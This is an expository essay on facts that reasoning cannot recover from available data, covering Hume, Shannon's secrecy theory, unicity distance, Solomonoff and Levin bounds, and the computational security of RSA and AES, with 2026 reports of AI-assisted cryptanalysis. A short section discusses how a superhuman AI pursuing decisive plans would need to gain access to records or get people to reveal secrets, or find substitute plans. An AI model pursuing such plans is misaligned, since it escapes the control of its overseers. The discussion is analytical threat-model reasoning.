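# Facts and Secrets That Reasoning Alone Cannot Recover

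## Facts that must be looked up rather than worked out

An underivable fact is one that no reasoner could work out from the available data, because the data fit more than one answer. Military plans, randomly generated keys, a fugitive's whereabouts and the last words of someone who died alone are often underivable. Philosophers, cryptographers and intelligence analysts have all written about such facts under different names.

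A fact that must be looked up differs from one that merely takes work to calculate. Someone who hasn't calculated the 1,000th binary digit of pi should give even odds to 0 and 1. But the digit follows from the definition of pi, so anyone with a suitable formula and enough patience can work it out, and a computer can do it in well under a second. Now suppose someone in a closed room has tossed a coin 1,000 times. A person outside should also give even odds to heads and tails for the last toss, but they have no evidence about how it landed, so more thought wouldn't change those odds. To find out, somebody has to open the door or ask whoever tossed the coin.

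### Necessary and contingent facts

The digit of pi is a necessary fact, meaning that it could not have been otherwise. The toss is a contingent fact, one that could have been otherwise, so logic and mathematics alone do not settle it. David Hume drew much the same distinction in 1748 in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a chapter of the *Enquiry* reproduced on the website Luminarium. He called necessary truths "relations of ideas" and the rest "matters of fact". The test is whether denying the statement involves a contradiction. It does for "three times five is half of thirty", but not for "the sun will rise tomorrow", however sure everyone is that it will. Hume thought that reason cannot establish matters of fact without experience. His example was Adam, who even with perfect powers of reasoning could not have inferred on the first day, from the look of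 water, that it would drown him.

A contingent fact can still be derived from other facts, and anyone who assumes otherwise will greatly underestimate reasoning. Hume asks how a man knows that an absent friend is in France. The man will cite some other fact, such as a letter from the friend or the friend's earlier promises. He can infer the friend's location from the letter because experience has taught him how letters are connected with their writers. Without the letter, or anything else connected with the friend's movements, he could not make the inference. Whether a fact can be derived therefore depends on the data a person has as well as on the fact.

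With the right data, people can infer some contingent facts decades in advance. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *Essay on probabilities*, tells how Edmond Halley recognised the comet of 1682 as the one seen in 1531 and 1607, and announced its return for late 1758 or early 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path, and put its closest approach to the sun near the beginning of April 1759. The comet came within about a month of that date. Old observations and the law of gravitation were enough to predict its return.

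Successes like this led Laplace to imagine an intelligence that knew, at one instant, all the forces in nature and the position of everything in it, and that could analyse all this. Nothing in the past or future would be uncertain to it. The passage begins with the word "given", and Laplace does not explain how the intelligence learns the position of every particle. People tend to remember its calculating power, but without the positions it would be as unable as anyone else to work out what it had not observed. This is so even if, as Laplace believed, the toss of a coin follows from earlier causes as strictly as the path of a comet, because the causes may fix the outcome completely while the data that anyone has do not fix it at all.

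### Logical and empirical uncertainty

The theory of reasoning makes the same distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer with an input wire and an output wire, running a known program. If the input came from a coin toss that an observer did not see, the observer has empirical uncertainty about the output, which only an observation can remove. If the program instead computes whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is odd or even, an observer who has not done the calculation has logical uncertainty, which more thinking can remove.

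Standard probability theory covers only empirical uncertainty. An ideal Bayesian assigns a probability to every statement and revises these probabilities by a fixed rule, Bayes' theorem, as observations come in. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of rational agents, points out that such a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues show how strong this assumption is with the example of the 87,653rd digit of pi. If that digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, since in logic any statement implies a true one. The rules of probability don't allow a reasoner to be surer of a statement than of what it implies. The ideal Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2 without calculating anything, even though it still gives the unseen coin a 50% chance of being heads.

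A useful test is to imagine a perfect reasoner, although none exists. If it could not answer a question using the data a real person has, then the answer cannot be derived from those data.

Real reasoners cannot easily tell whether they need to look a fact up or could work it out. Garrabrant and colleagues constructed an algorithm that gives sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. If late digits of pi are hard to predict, it learns to assign about 10% to the claim that a particular late digit is 7, the same probability it should give to rolling a 7 on an unseen ten-sided die. The probability alone does not show whether more thought would change it. This is one reason people confuse facts that are hard to compute with facts that are not in the data.

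Most practical questions require both looking things up and working things out. To locate a drifting lifeboat, someone has to find out where the ship sank and then calculate where known currents have carried the boat since. Reasoning can also fail to settle a mathematical question, because Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that any sufficiently rich system of axioms leaves some sentences undecided. Any digit of pi can still be worked out, since each takes only a finite calculation.

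### Measuring what is missing

Information missing from the data can be measured in bits. The result of one unseen toss of a fair coin is one bit, and a guess at it is right half the time. Each further toss adds a bit and halves the chance of guessing all the results correctly, so the chance is one in four for two tosses, one in 1,024 for ten, and 2^-*n* for *n*.

Modern encryption commonly uses keys of 256 random bits. Laplace defined probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally possible ones, so the chance of guessing such a key in one try is 1 in 2^256, or about 1 in 10^77. Intelligence doesn't improve that chance. Suppose a guesser's method picks the string *g* with probability *p*(*g*). The key equals *g* with probability 2^-256 whichever string *g* is, because the key was generated independently of the method. The chance of success is therefore the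 sum of *p*(*g*) × 2^-256 over all strings, which is 2^-256 because the *p*(*g*) add up to 1. Making a trillion different guesses a second since the Big Bang would raise the chance only to about 4 in 10^48. Information about the key helps more, since each bit that someone reads over the owner's shoulder doubles the chance.

This result depends on the key being random. People who make up their own passwords favour names and dates, and a guesser who knows that will beat one who does not. When some possibilities are likelier than others, a weighted average called entropy replaces simple counting. The result also assumes that the guesser has nothing made with the key. A message enciphered with it may well contain enough information to identify the key, and then the obstacle is the amount of computing needed to find it.

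### What can be missing, and who has it

A random key is the purest example of a fact that can't be derived, but it is easy in one respect because it is stored somewhere. The device that generated the key has a copy, and usually so does the device that unlocks the message. Often no person has ever seen it. If both devices erase their copies, the key is lost.

Somebody knows a private intention, though it may take some effort to find out who. Before India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, the Indian government told as few people as possible, and the United States seems to have had no spy among them. Indian diplomats assured the Americans that no test was coming, and may have believed it. But Treverton's *Reshaping National Intelligence for an Age of Information* also quotes the governing party's published programme, which promised to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". Officials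 in Washington had taken this as campaign talk. A few days before the test, an obscure Sikh newsletter in British Columbia reported feverish activity near the test site. So someone working from public material could have learned the general aim, but perhaps not the exact date.

A location may be known to many people, to one or to none. While Osama bin Laden was still at large, the journalist Malcolm Gladwell wrote, in an essay quoted by the blog Isegoria, that the question of where he was hiding had an answer, which would probably come from someone close to him. There may be no one who knows where a sunken ship lies, but a search can still find it. Other locations only seem to be unrecorded. Two of the September 11 hijackers lived in San Diego under their own names in 2000, and Treverton notes in *Intelligence for an Age of Terror* that California's motor-vehicle records held hijackers' real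 addresses. The last the FBI had heard from the CIA was that the two men were abroad. The government could have worked out where they were from its own files, but it failed to look.

Some accidents of history are easy to look up, and others may be impossible to recover. Nobody could deduce from first principles which side of the road a country drives on, but any visitor learns it in a minute. What two Roman soldiers said to each other on a march is also a historical accident, but the people who knew died long ago. All that can remain is a trace, a present physical or written effect from which someone can infer the past event. In Hume's example, someone who finds a watch on a desert island can infer that people were once there, but not what they talked about.

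Some outcomes are not settled yet, such as the result of a future coin toss or vote. No one knows them, not even the people whose actions will decide them.

### Secrets and mysteries

Intelligence services care whether anyone has the answer, because spying can help only if someone does. The political scientist Joseph Nye, who had chaired the US National Intelligence Council, wrote about this distinction between secrets and mysteries in 1994 and explained it to a commission on American intelligence two years later. "Secrets are things which you can steal," said Nye (1996) in *Testimony of Joseph Nye*, giving the size of the warhead on a Soviet SS-20 missile as an example. Spying does not help with mysteries, because the people one would spy on do not know the answer either. For example, Boris Yeltsin, then president of Russia, did not know whether he would still be in power in a year. Two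 months later the CIA's head of analysis, Gannon (1996), made the same point in *DDI Speech 3/20/96* with the question of whether Yeltsin would have another heart attack before the June election.

Nye thought the end of the Cold War had raised the share of policymakers' questions that were mysteries, and worried that agencies proud of their stolen secrets would neglect open sources. As an illustration, he guessed that clandestine material might supply 90% of the answer to a question about North Korea, and 10% of the answer to one about the environment or AIDS.

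Gregory Treverton, a former vice chairman of the same council, prefers to contrast mysteries with puzzles. Smithsonian magazine's *Risks and Riddles* gives examples of puzzles, which have answers: how many missiles the Soviet Union had, where they were and how far they could fly. A mystery has no definite answer yet, because the answer depends on the future interaction of many factors. Treverton adds that no evidence can settle a mystery for certain, since mysteries are typically about people rather than things.

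"Puzzle" is usefully wider than "secret" because it includes facts that nobody knows yet, such as the amount of oil under an undrilled field, which can be learned only by drilling. Treverton uses "mystery" less precisely. The Smithsonian article counts the September 11 plot as a mystery until the hijackers boarded, because the clues were buried among too many other warnings. But the plotters knew their plan, so by Nye's test it was a secret, though its success was still a mystery. Treverton also suggests that analysts would have done better to treat Iraq's supposed weapons as a mystery, because they would then have considered what Saddam Hussein was thinking and why he might boast of weapons he did not have. This may be good advice about method, but whether the weapons existed was still a settled fact, and some Iraqis knew it. "Mystery" is best kept for questions that nobody can yet answer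 because the outcome is still open.

### Why the question arises for AI

If the decisive plans of an AI system far better than people at reasoning need underivable facts, the system still has to observe, gain access to records or get people to tell it. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that even unlimited cognitive ability would not bring unlimited skill in dealing with the world, chiefly because some physical systems magnify tiny errors of measurement. *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026), by Brenner, the former head of US counterintelligence policy, says that AI systems can have vast amounts of data and still lack the data they need, for instance about North Korea. However, a LessWrong commenter replied to *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that a capable system would come up with plans that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things. The same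 could be true of secrets, since a burglar who cannot learn the combination of a safe may be able to drill it. The wider dispute about AI risk is partly about how many important plans allow such substitutes.

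## What computation can and cannot extract from data

It helps to know how much the available data already contain about a fact before sending someone to look it up. Information theory, which the American mathematician Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, measures this in bits. It also limits how much any reasoner, however clever, can learn about the fact from those data.

### Entropy and mutual information

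Suppose a submarine is in one of four ports, two on the north coast and two on the south, and all four are equally likely. An outsider's uncertainty is two bits, because two yes-or-no questions would settle the matter. In general, if a quantity *X* takes the value *x* with probability *p*(*x*), its entropy is

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*).

The term −log₂ *p*(*x*) is the surprise of outcome *x*, and the sum averages it over all outcomes. For the four ports this gives 4 × ¼ × 2 = 2 bits. If the submarine spent 70% of its time in one port and 10% in each of the others, the entropy would be only 1.36 bits.

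Now a fisherman reports which coast the submarine is on. If he is always right, two ports remain possible, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. The conditional entropy *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the average uncertainty about *X* that remains once *Y* is known. The mutual information *I*(*X*;*Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the amount by which knowing *Y* reduces the uncertainty, here one bit. If the fisherman is right only nine times in ten, the outsider still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the coast and one bit about which port on that coast, so the report provides 0.53 bits of information.

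### Why processing adds nothing

Suppose a translator puts the fisherman's report into English, and an analyst summarises the translation. The summary depends on the submarine's position only through the original report. When *X*, *Y* and *Z* form a chain of this kind, with *Z* depending on *X* only through *Y*, the data-processing inequality holds:

*I*(*X*;*Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*;*Y*).

To prove it, take the information that *Y* and *Z* together give about *X*, and split it in two ways:

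*I*(*X*;*Y*,*Z*) = *I*(*X*;*Y*) + *I*(*X*;*Z*|*Y*) = *I*(*X*;*Z*) + *I*(*X*;*Y*|*Z*).

The term *I*(*X*;*Z*|*Y*) is the information about the submarine's position that the summary adds for someone who already has the report. It is zero because, for a given report, the summary does not depend on the position. The term *I*(*X*;*Y*|*Z*) cannot be negative, since learning something never raises uncertainty on average. So *I*(*X*;*Y*), which equals *I*(*X*;*Z*) + *I*(*X*;*Y*|*Z*), is at least *I*(*X*;*Z*).

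Processing data adds no information about its source. This holds for any processing, including a translation, a million years of thought or a run of coin tosses, so *Z* could be the final opinion of the best reasoner imaginable. The same inequality applies to decay. A weathered trace is a processed copy of a fresh one, so no later analysis of it can restore the information it has lost.

People can easily misapply this result by leaving some of what the reasoner knows out of *Y*. An analyst who remembers that the submarine's crew have families in the north can get more out of the fisherman's report than a stranger can, because the memory is also data. The inequality also limits reasoning to the information in the data without determining how much information that is, and data often contain far more than they seem to. Shannon's work on ciphers has examples of both extremes.

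### The one-time pad

In his 1949 paper *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, Shannon asked how much an eavesdropper with unlimited time and manpower could learn. He assumed that the eavesdropper knows how the cipher works but doesn't have the key. The eavesdropper starts with a probability for each possible message and revises these probabilities after intercepting the encrypted message. A cipher has perfect secrecy if the revised probabilities always equal the original ones.

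The one-time pad achieves this. It adds a fresh random key letter to each letter of the message, counting A as 0 and Z as 25 and starting again at A after Z. Smart, in *Cryptography*, a textbook, enciphers HELLO with the key FUIAT and gets MYTLH. An eavesdropper who has MYTLH can try other keys:

| Key | MYTLH decrypts to |
|---|---|
| FUIAT | HELLO |
| TKQLJ | TODAY |
| ZUYHQ | NEVER |

There are 11,881,376 possible five-letter keys, and trying them all on MYTLH produces every five-letter string exactly once. A computer can print the complete list in seconds, and the list is certain to include the true message, but it also includes every other five-letter message. Because the keys are equally likely, the ciphertext gives no reason to prefer one entry to another. The eavesdropper learns only that someone sent five letters, and Shannon pointed out in a footnote that the sender can hide even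 this by transmitting enciphered blanks when there is no message to send.

This kind of protection, which holds against unlimited computing, is information-theoretic security. It requires a lot of key. Write *M* for the message, *K* for the key and *C* for the ciphertext. Under perfect secrecy,

*H*(*M*) = *H*(*M*|*C*) ≤ *H*(*K*|*C*) ≤ *H*(*K*).

The equality on the left defines perfect secrecy, which means that seeing the ciphertext does not change the uncertainty about the message. The first inequality holds because the ciphertext and the key together reveal the message, so once the ciphertext is known, the message cannot be more uncertain than the key. The second holds because seeing the ciphertext cannot, on average, make the key more uncertain. The key therefore needs at least as much entropy as the message. One random bit is enough to completely hide a yes or a no, and a 256-bit key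 can completely hide at most 256 bits of message.

A cipher with less key than this must leak information about the message. Smart gives a toy example with four possible messages and only three keys. One of the messages, *d*, has an initial probability of 30%. One of the ciphertexts rules out two of the other messages and raises the probability of *d* to 86%. Averaged over all the ciphertexts, interception cuts the entropy of the message from 1.95 bits to 1.08. This reduction of 0.87 bits is the most information about the message that anyone could extract on average, and applying Bayes' theorem correctly extracts all of it.

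Using a pad twice also makes it insecure. If the eavesdropper subtracts one ciphertext from the other, the key cancels out, leaving the difference between the two messages. When both are in ordinary English, this is often enough to recover them. Shannon noted that codebreakers could usually solve ciphers whose key was a passage of meaningful text, which is nearly the same problem. American codebreakers in the Venona project were able to decrypt some Soviet messages because the Soviets had reused pads.

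### Unicity distance

Most ciphers use a short key for a long message, so an eavesdropper's uncertainty falls as more letters come in. Shannon calculated this letter by letter for the Caesar cipher, which shifts the whole alphabet by a fixed amount and so has only 26 keys. His sample text, "creases to", started at a random point in a book, in the middle of the word "increases". After three enciphered letters, an ideal codebreaker gives a 44% probability to PER, 25% to LAN, 17% to TIV and 11% to CRE, the correct answer. After four letters, PERN leads CREA by 63% to 37%. After five, only CREAS remains. The codebreaker reasons correctly throughout, but its best guess is wrong after each of the first four letters.

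To find how many letters a cipher can stand in general, note that someone who knows the message and the key can work out the ciphertext, and someone who knows the ciphertext and the key can work out the message. Both pairs therefore have the same entropy. Since the sender chooses the key independently of the message, *H*(*M*) + *H*(*K*) = *H*(*C*) + *H*(*K*|*C*), which rearranges to

*H*(*K*|*C*) = *H*(*K*) + *H*(*M*) − *H*(*C*).

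If every string of letters were equally likely, each letter would carry log₂ 26 = 4.7 bits. English is far more predictable than that. A common estimate is about 1.5 bits a letter, and the difference of 3.2 bits is the redundancy, *D*. A message of *N* letters then has an entropy of about 1.5*N* bits, while the ciphertext has at most 4.7*N*. So

*H*(*K*|*C*) ≥ *H*(*K*) − *DN*.

Each intercepted letter removes at most *D* bits of uncertainty about the key, so the initial uncertainty, *H*(*K*), cannot fall to zero before *N* = *H*(*K*)/*D* letters have been intercepted. Shannon called *N* the unicity distance.

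So far, the formula gives only a minimum. To show that typical ciphers come close to it, Shannon modelled a complicated cipher as one in which decrypting with any wrong key gives a random string. There are about 2^*H*(*K*) keys, and a random string of *N* letters is sensible English with probability about 2^−*DN*. The expected number of wrong keys that give a sensible message is therefore about 2^(*H*(*K*) − *DN*), which falls below one once *N* exceeds *H*(*K*)/*D*.

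A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, as in newspaper puzzles. There are 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10^26, so the key has log₂(26!) = 88.4 bits of entropy. Dividing by English's redundancy of 3.2 bits a letter gives a unicity distance of about 28 letters. Shannon got 27. He used a lower redundancy, about 2.3 bits a letter, but also allowed for short messages not using the whole alphabet and so involving only part of the key. In experiments, the figure is between 20 and 30.

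Below that length, an unlimited reasoner can list every message that fits and give each its correct probability, but it cannot choose reliably among them. With eight letters of ciphertext, about an eighth of all reasonable English sequences of that length fit. With 15, there are usually still quite a few. Well above 28 letters, only one sensible message fits, and an unlimited reasoner always finds it. The data are sufficient at that length, so anyone who fails lacks skill or computing time.

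Shannon saw that the unicity distance gives a test for claimed solutions. If a proposed key decrypts a ciphertext much longer than the unicity distance into readable text, the solution is trustworthy. If the ciphertext is about that length or shorter, the solution is highly suspicious, because an ingenious person can find several others. He had in mind the hidden messages that enthusiasts have found in Shakespeare. The test is just as useful for solutions produced by a machine, which could generate false ones faster and make them more persuasive.

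A message with no redundancy, such as a string of random letters, can't be recovered even from a simple substitution cipher, however much ciphertext the eavesdropper collects. So a codebreaker needs some knowledge of what messages are like as well as the ciphertext. Shannon suggested reducing redundancy by deleting the vowels before enciphering, which he thought would make the unicity distance three or four times as long.

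By the same formula, 80 letters of encrypted English are enough to determine a key of 256 random bits. In principle, most encrypted traffic could therefore be decrypted without being given the key. Only the amount of computation required protects it, which is called computational security.

### Limits for an ideal learner

Ciphers are an unusually simple case because the codebreaker knows the rules and lacks only the key. Someone trying to predict the world has to learn the rules as well. In the 1960s the American researcher Ray Solomonoff described an ideal learner for this problem. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and predicts by a weighted vote among them. A program of *L* bits gets the weight 2^−*L*, so simpler explanations count for more.

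*Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (Solomonoff, 2003) gives a limit on the error of the predictions. Suppose a process generates a sequence of bits, and the shortest program that describes the process is *k* bits long. For each bit, square the difference between the learner's probability and the true probability. The expected total of these squares stays below about ½ *k* ln 2, or 0.35*k*, however long the sequence is. For a process that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the expected total is at most about 350, whether the learner makes a thousand predictions or a billion.

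However, the bound compares the learner's probabilities with the true probabilities, not with the actual outcomes. If the process is a fair coin, the learner soon settles on 50% but will forever get about half the tosses wrong.

The bound is also very weak for a particular random string, because such a string has no short description. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) contrasts one thousand 9s, which a few words describe completely, with a random thousand-digit number, which one can only write out. For a random key of *n* bits, *k* is therefore about *n*, and the bound is about 0.35*n*. Predicting 50% for every bit gives a total squared error of only 0.25*n*, which is within the bound, so the theorem doesn't rule out that the ideal learner predicts none of the key. If the key then repeats, the learner can predict the second copy almost perfectly because it has seen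 the first.

No computer can run Solomonoff's learner exactly, and its guarantee does not automatically hold for approximations. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that an approximation can be arbitrarily close to the ideal, by a standard measure of distance between probabilities, and still have a total error that grows exponentially with the complexity of the process that generates the data. Real learners can therefore predict much less accurately than the data would allow.

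Shannon's inequality is about averages over many possible secrets. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proved a version for individual strings in his 1984 paper *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*. He illustrated it with the remark that "Torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime!" Levin measured the information one string has about another by the length saved when the two are described together instead of separately. Running a program on the first string cannot increase this amount by more than a constant that depends on the program. The constant is needed because the program may contain the secret, which makes the program part of the data. Random processing can add information only by luck, and the chance of gaining *n* bits is at most about 2^−*n*, the same as the chance of guessing them.

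Levin stated laws of this kind in 1974 without proofs, and Vereshchagin (2019) supplied the last missing proof in *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974*. In *Forbidden Information*, Levin argues for a broader principle, which no one has proved, that no physically possible process, mechanical or not, can increase information about a specific sequence. He also proves that any consistent way of settling every statement of arithmetic would contain a great deal of information about certain sequences that no program can compute. If the broader principle is right, finding such a method by insight would be as infeasible as guessing a long password.

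### Proofs, self-play and usable information

This seems to conflict with experience, because computation plainly produces knowledge. Mathematicians prove theorems without making observations. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, started with little more than the rules of chess and became stronger than any human by playing against itself. The rules and the training method are both short, while the trained network contains megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the value of pieces. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) notes that AlphaZero still learned almost nothing by Shannon's measure or Levin's, and calls this conclusion "clearly missing the mark".

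They trace the trouble to an assumption both theories share, that the reasoner has unlimited computing power. Such a reasoner, given the rules of chess, would already know the best move in every position, just as an ideal Bayesian already knows every digit of pi. A reasoner with limited computing power can learn something new from being shown a good move.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) had earlier built this difference into a definition in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They define a reasoner's uncertainty about *Y* given *X* as the lowest average surprise that any prediction method available to the reasoner achieves. The usable information in *X* is the amount by which having *X* lowers that uncertainty. A message encrypted with a public key that everyone knows has the same Shannon information as the plain text, because an unlimited reasoner could convert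 one into the other. A reader who cannot decrypt it gets almost nothing from it. Decryption therefore creates usable information, so the data-processing inequality, under which processing data cannot add information, fails for limited reasoners.

That concedes part of the objection, but the concession does not extend to facts that the data leave open. Xu and colleagues prove that if *X* and *Y* are independent, *X* gives every reasoner zero usable information about *Y*, and that restricting a reasoner's methods never reduces its uncertainty. An unlimited reasoner's uncertainty is the ordinary conditional entropy *H*(*Y*|*X*), so a limited reasoner can approach that value by computing more but can never get below it.

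Finzi and colleagues separate the patterns in data from the noise. Among programs that run within a given time limit, they look for the one that minimizes the sum of its own length and the number of bits needed to specify the data with its help. The length of this program is the "epiplexity", the amount of structure that an observer with that much computing time can learn. The number of remaining bits is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what looks random to that observer.

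One experiment used cellular automata, rows of cells that change step by step according to the state of their neighbours. Language models were trained to predict, from a random row of 64 cells, what the row would be 48 steps later. The first row fully determines the later one, so an observer who knew the rule and had unlimited computing power would need nothing else. The models learned rule 15 almost at once and made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54 they kept improving as training went on, and they acquired a good deal of structure in the form of shortcuts for a calculation they could not carry out in full.

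*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) describes the same effect in simulated market crises. A model may have a lot to learn from the simulated price paths, but giving it the simulator's code can sharply reduce that amount. Chess is similar, since AlphaZero used its thousands of hours of computing to work out consequences of rules it had from the start.

Another experiment by Finzi and colleagues comes closest to testing the limit directly. They ran rule 30 for four steps on a random row of 32 cells and trained a model to predict the result from the starting row with some of its cells hidden. With enough training, the model's average loss on the whole result fell to one bit per hidden cell, which is the amount of information withheld, and more computing did not lower it further. The computing needed to reach that level grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as expected if the model was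 in effect trying every possibility.

Finzi and colleagues give configuration files full of randomly generated access keys as an example of data with almost nothing to learn. They show that a string of *n* random bits has a time-bounded entropy of at least *n*, no matter how much time the observer has, and an epiplexity close to zero.

Self-play can teach a program a great deal about a game whose rules it knows, including games with hidden information. A program that has played millions of hands of poker against itself will bet much better than a beginner, but it still has to estimate which cards its opponent is holding.

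## Secrets protected only by the cost of computing

Nearly all the keys that protect bank transfers, private messages and software updates have only computational security. Once in use, these keys are derivable but hard to compute, so a much better reasoner could in principle find a shortcut to them.

### Why the data already fix the key

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is a symmetric cipher, so sender and receiver use the same key. Computers usually store each character of English in eight bits, of which about 1.5 are information and 6.5 are redundancy. Shannon's formula for the unicity distance therefore gives 128/6.5, or about 20, as the number of enciphered characters needed to determine a 128-bit key. "Meet me at the bridge" is long enough. An eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could decrypt it with all 2^128 keys, and the chance that any wrong key also produced sensible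 English would be under 1%.

Public-key systems give outsiders even more information. The owner publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt, and keeps a matching private key for decrypting. In RSA, the oldest and most widely used of these systems, the owner picks two large prime numbers and publishes their product. If the primes are 53 and 61, the product is 3,233. Anyone who can factor 3,233 can calculate the private key in a few steps, and only one pair of primes has that product. The public key therefore leaves zero bits of uncertainty about the private key, even if nobody ever sends a message. A typical real product has 2,048 bits, or 617 decimal digits.

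Sometimes many possible keys fit the data, but this ambiguity protects nothing. A common type of Bitcoin address is a 160-bit digest of a public key, while a private key has 256 bits, so about 2^96 private keys fit each address. Until the owner spends from the address, which reveals the public key, even a reasoner with unlimited computing power could not tell which of these keys the owner has. But a thief would not need to know, because they could spend the coins with any of them.

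Computational security also has to last as long as the secret matters. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote the US National Security Agency's (NSA) warning that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once the capabilities become available". An encrypted message recorded today will still determine its key in 20 years, when the calculation may be much easier.

### The energy needed to try every key

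The simplest attack is to try every key. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. An ordinary counter overwrites at least one bit at each step, so at 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of empty space, each step uses at least 2.6 × 10^−23 joules. Counting through 2^256 keys, without testing any of them, would take about 3 × 10^54 joules. That is some 25 billion times the energy the Sun will give out in its ten-billion-year lifetime, which is roughly 1.2 × 10^44 joules.

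The same argument is much weaker for 128-bit keys. At room temperature, counting through 2^128 values would take at least 270 terawatt-hours, roughly Britain's annual electricity use. But real machines use far more energy than this minimum, and they have to test each key as well as count it. Together, the computers that mine Bitcoin make about 10^21 guesses a second. At that rate, 2^128 guesses would take about 11 billion years.

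Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle do any calculation reversibly, without erasing anything, and such a machine could count using very little energy if it ran slowly enough. It would still need time for 2^256 steps. A quantum computer using an algorithm that Lov Grover published in 1996 could search 2^256 keys in about 2^128 steps. Those steps have to follow one another, so a million quantum computers sharing the work would finish only a thousand times sooner than one. Theorists have proved that no quantum method can do much better if it can only test keys.

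These figures do not limit an attacker who finds a faster mathematical method. With RSA, for example, factoring the public key is far quicker than trying keys one at a time. By the usual estimate, the best published factoring method would need about 2^112 operations for a 2,048-bit key, which is still out of reach.

### Assumptions that nobody has proved

Nobody has proved that any widely used cipher lacks a shortcut for breaking it. *Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it* (Sabin and Olson, 2026) points out that people trust most modern encryption because decades of attempts to break it have failed.

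The best-known open question here is whether P equals NP, meaning whether a computer can always find a solution quickly if it can check one quickly. A computer can check a proposed key quickly, so if P equals NP, some method can find the key to any practical cipher in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the key's length. The question was still open in late November 2026, according to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026).

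AI has settled some questions related to P versus NP. On 23 November OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof that VP differs from VNP. This is the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, and many computer scientists had thought a proof was well out of reach. OpenAI has also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how fast the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow with their size. The theorist Scott Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that "a proof of P ≠ NP is not far".

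A proof that P ≠ NP would not make encryption safe, because it would show only that some problems have hard cases, whereas a cipher needs almost every randomly chosen key to be hard to find. Most theorists also doubt that factoring is among the hardest problems in NP, so it could turn out to be easy even if P ≠ NP. A proof that P = NP might still give a method too slow to use. Nicky Mouha, a former cryptographer at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), told Basu and Sabin that almost all cryptography would then be "theoretically breakable, though not necessarily broken in practice".

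Factoring itself is open in the sense that nobody has published a fast method for ordinary computers or proved that none exists. (Peter Shor found a fast method for quantum computers in 1994, but nobody has built one large enough to use it on real keys.) The public record moved twice in September 2026. Someone factored RSA-260, a challenge number of 260 digits, and the 896-bit RSA-896 followed 16 days later, as Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reported. For RSA-896, Stephen Weis of Anthropic had the company's model Claude adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs). The calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*

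By the standard formula for how the best published method scales, factoring a 2,048-bit RSA number takes about 30 billion times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one, which would be around a trillion GPU-years. The gap is smaller for the 1,024-bit keys that some old systems still use. In November, Google DeepMind's agents found ways to make attacks on those keys cheaper, while keys of 2,048 bits and more remained secure (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*).

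At the end of the month there were rumours that an AI company had privately broken RSA-2048. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* that Germany's cybersecurity agency took them seriously enough to review the claim. On 2 December the NSA and two other US bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Eight technology companies, including the internet company Cloudflare, backed the call. Cloudflare's chief executive told administrators to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve systems were affected. The company moved its own deadline for a full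 switch from 2029 to 2027 (Cloudflare, 2026).

The public evidence suggests less than a complete break. The Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the research had not broken RSA-2048, according to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). The NSA also suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet change, Matishak and Martin note, which would be odd advice if the agency knew of a fast way to factor large numbers. The companies' finding is, for now, a secret in Nye's sense, but because it is about mathematics, a rival with a good enough model could rediscover it without stealing anything.

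### AI attacks on modern ciphers

In July 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found improved attacks on HAWK and on a weakened form of AES. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, used to prove who sent something, and a candidate for one of NIST's post-quantum standards. It had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, and the person supervising it was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. The HAWK attack reduced the work of recovering a key for HAWK-256, the smallest version, from about 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the calculation now takes about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server.

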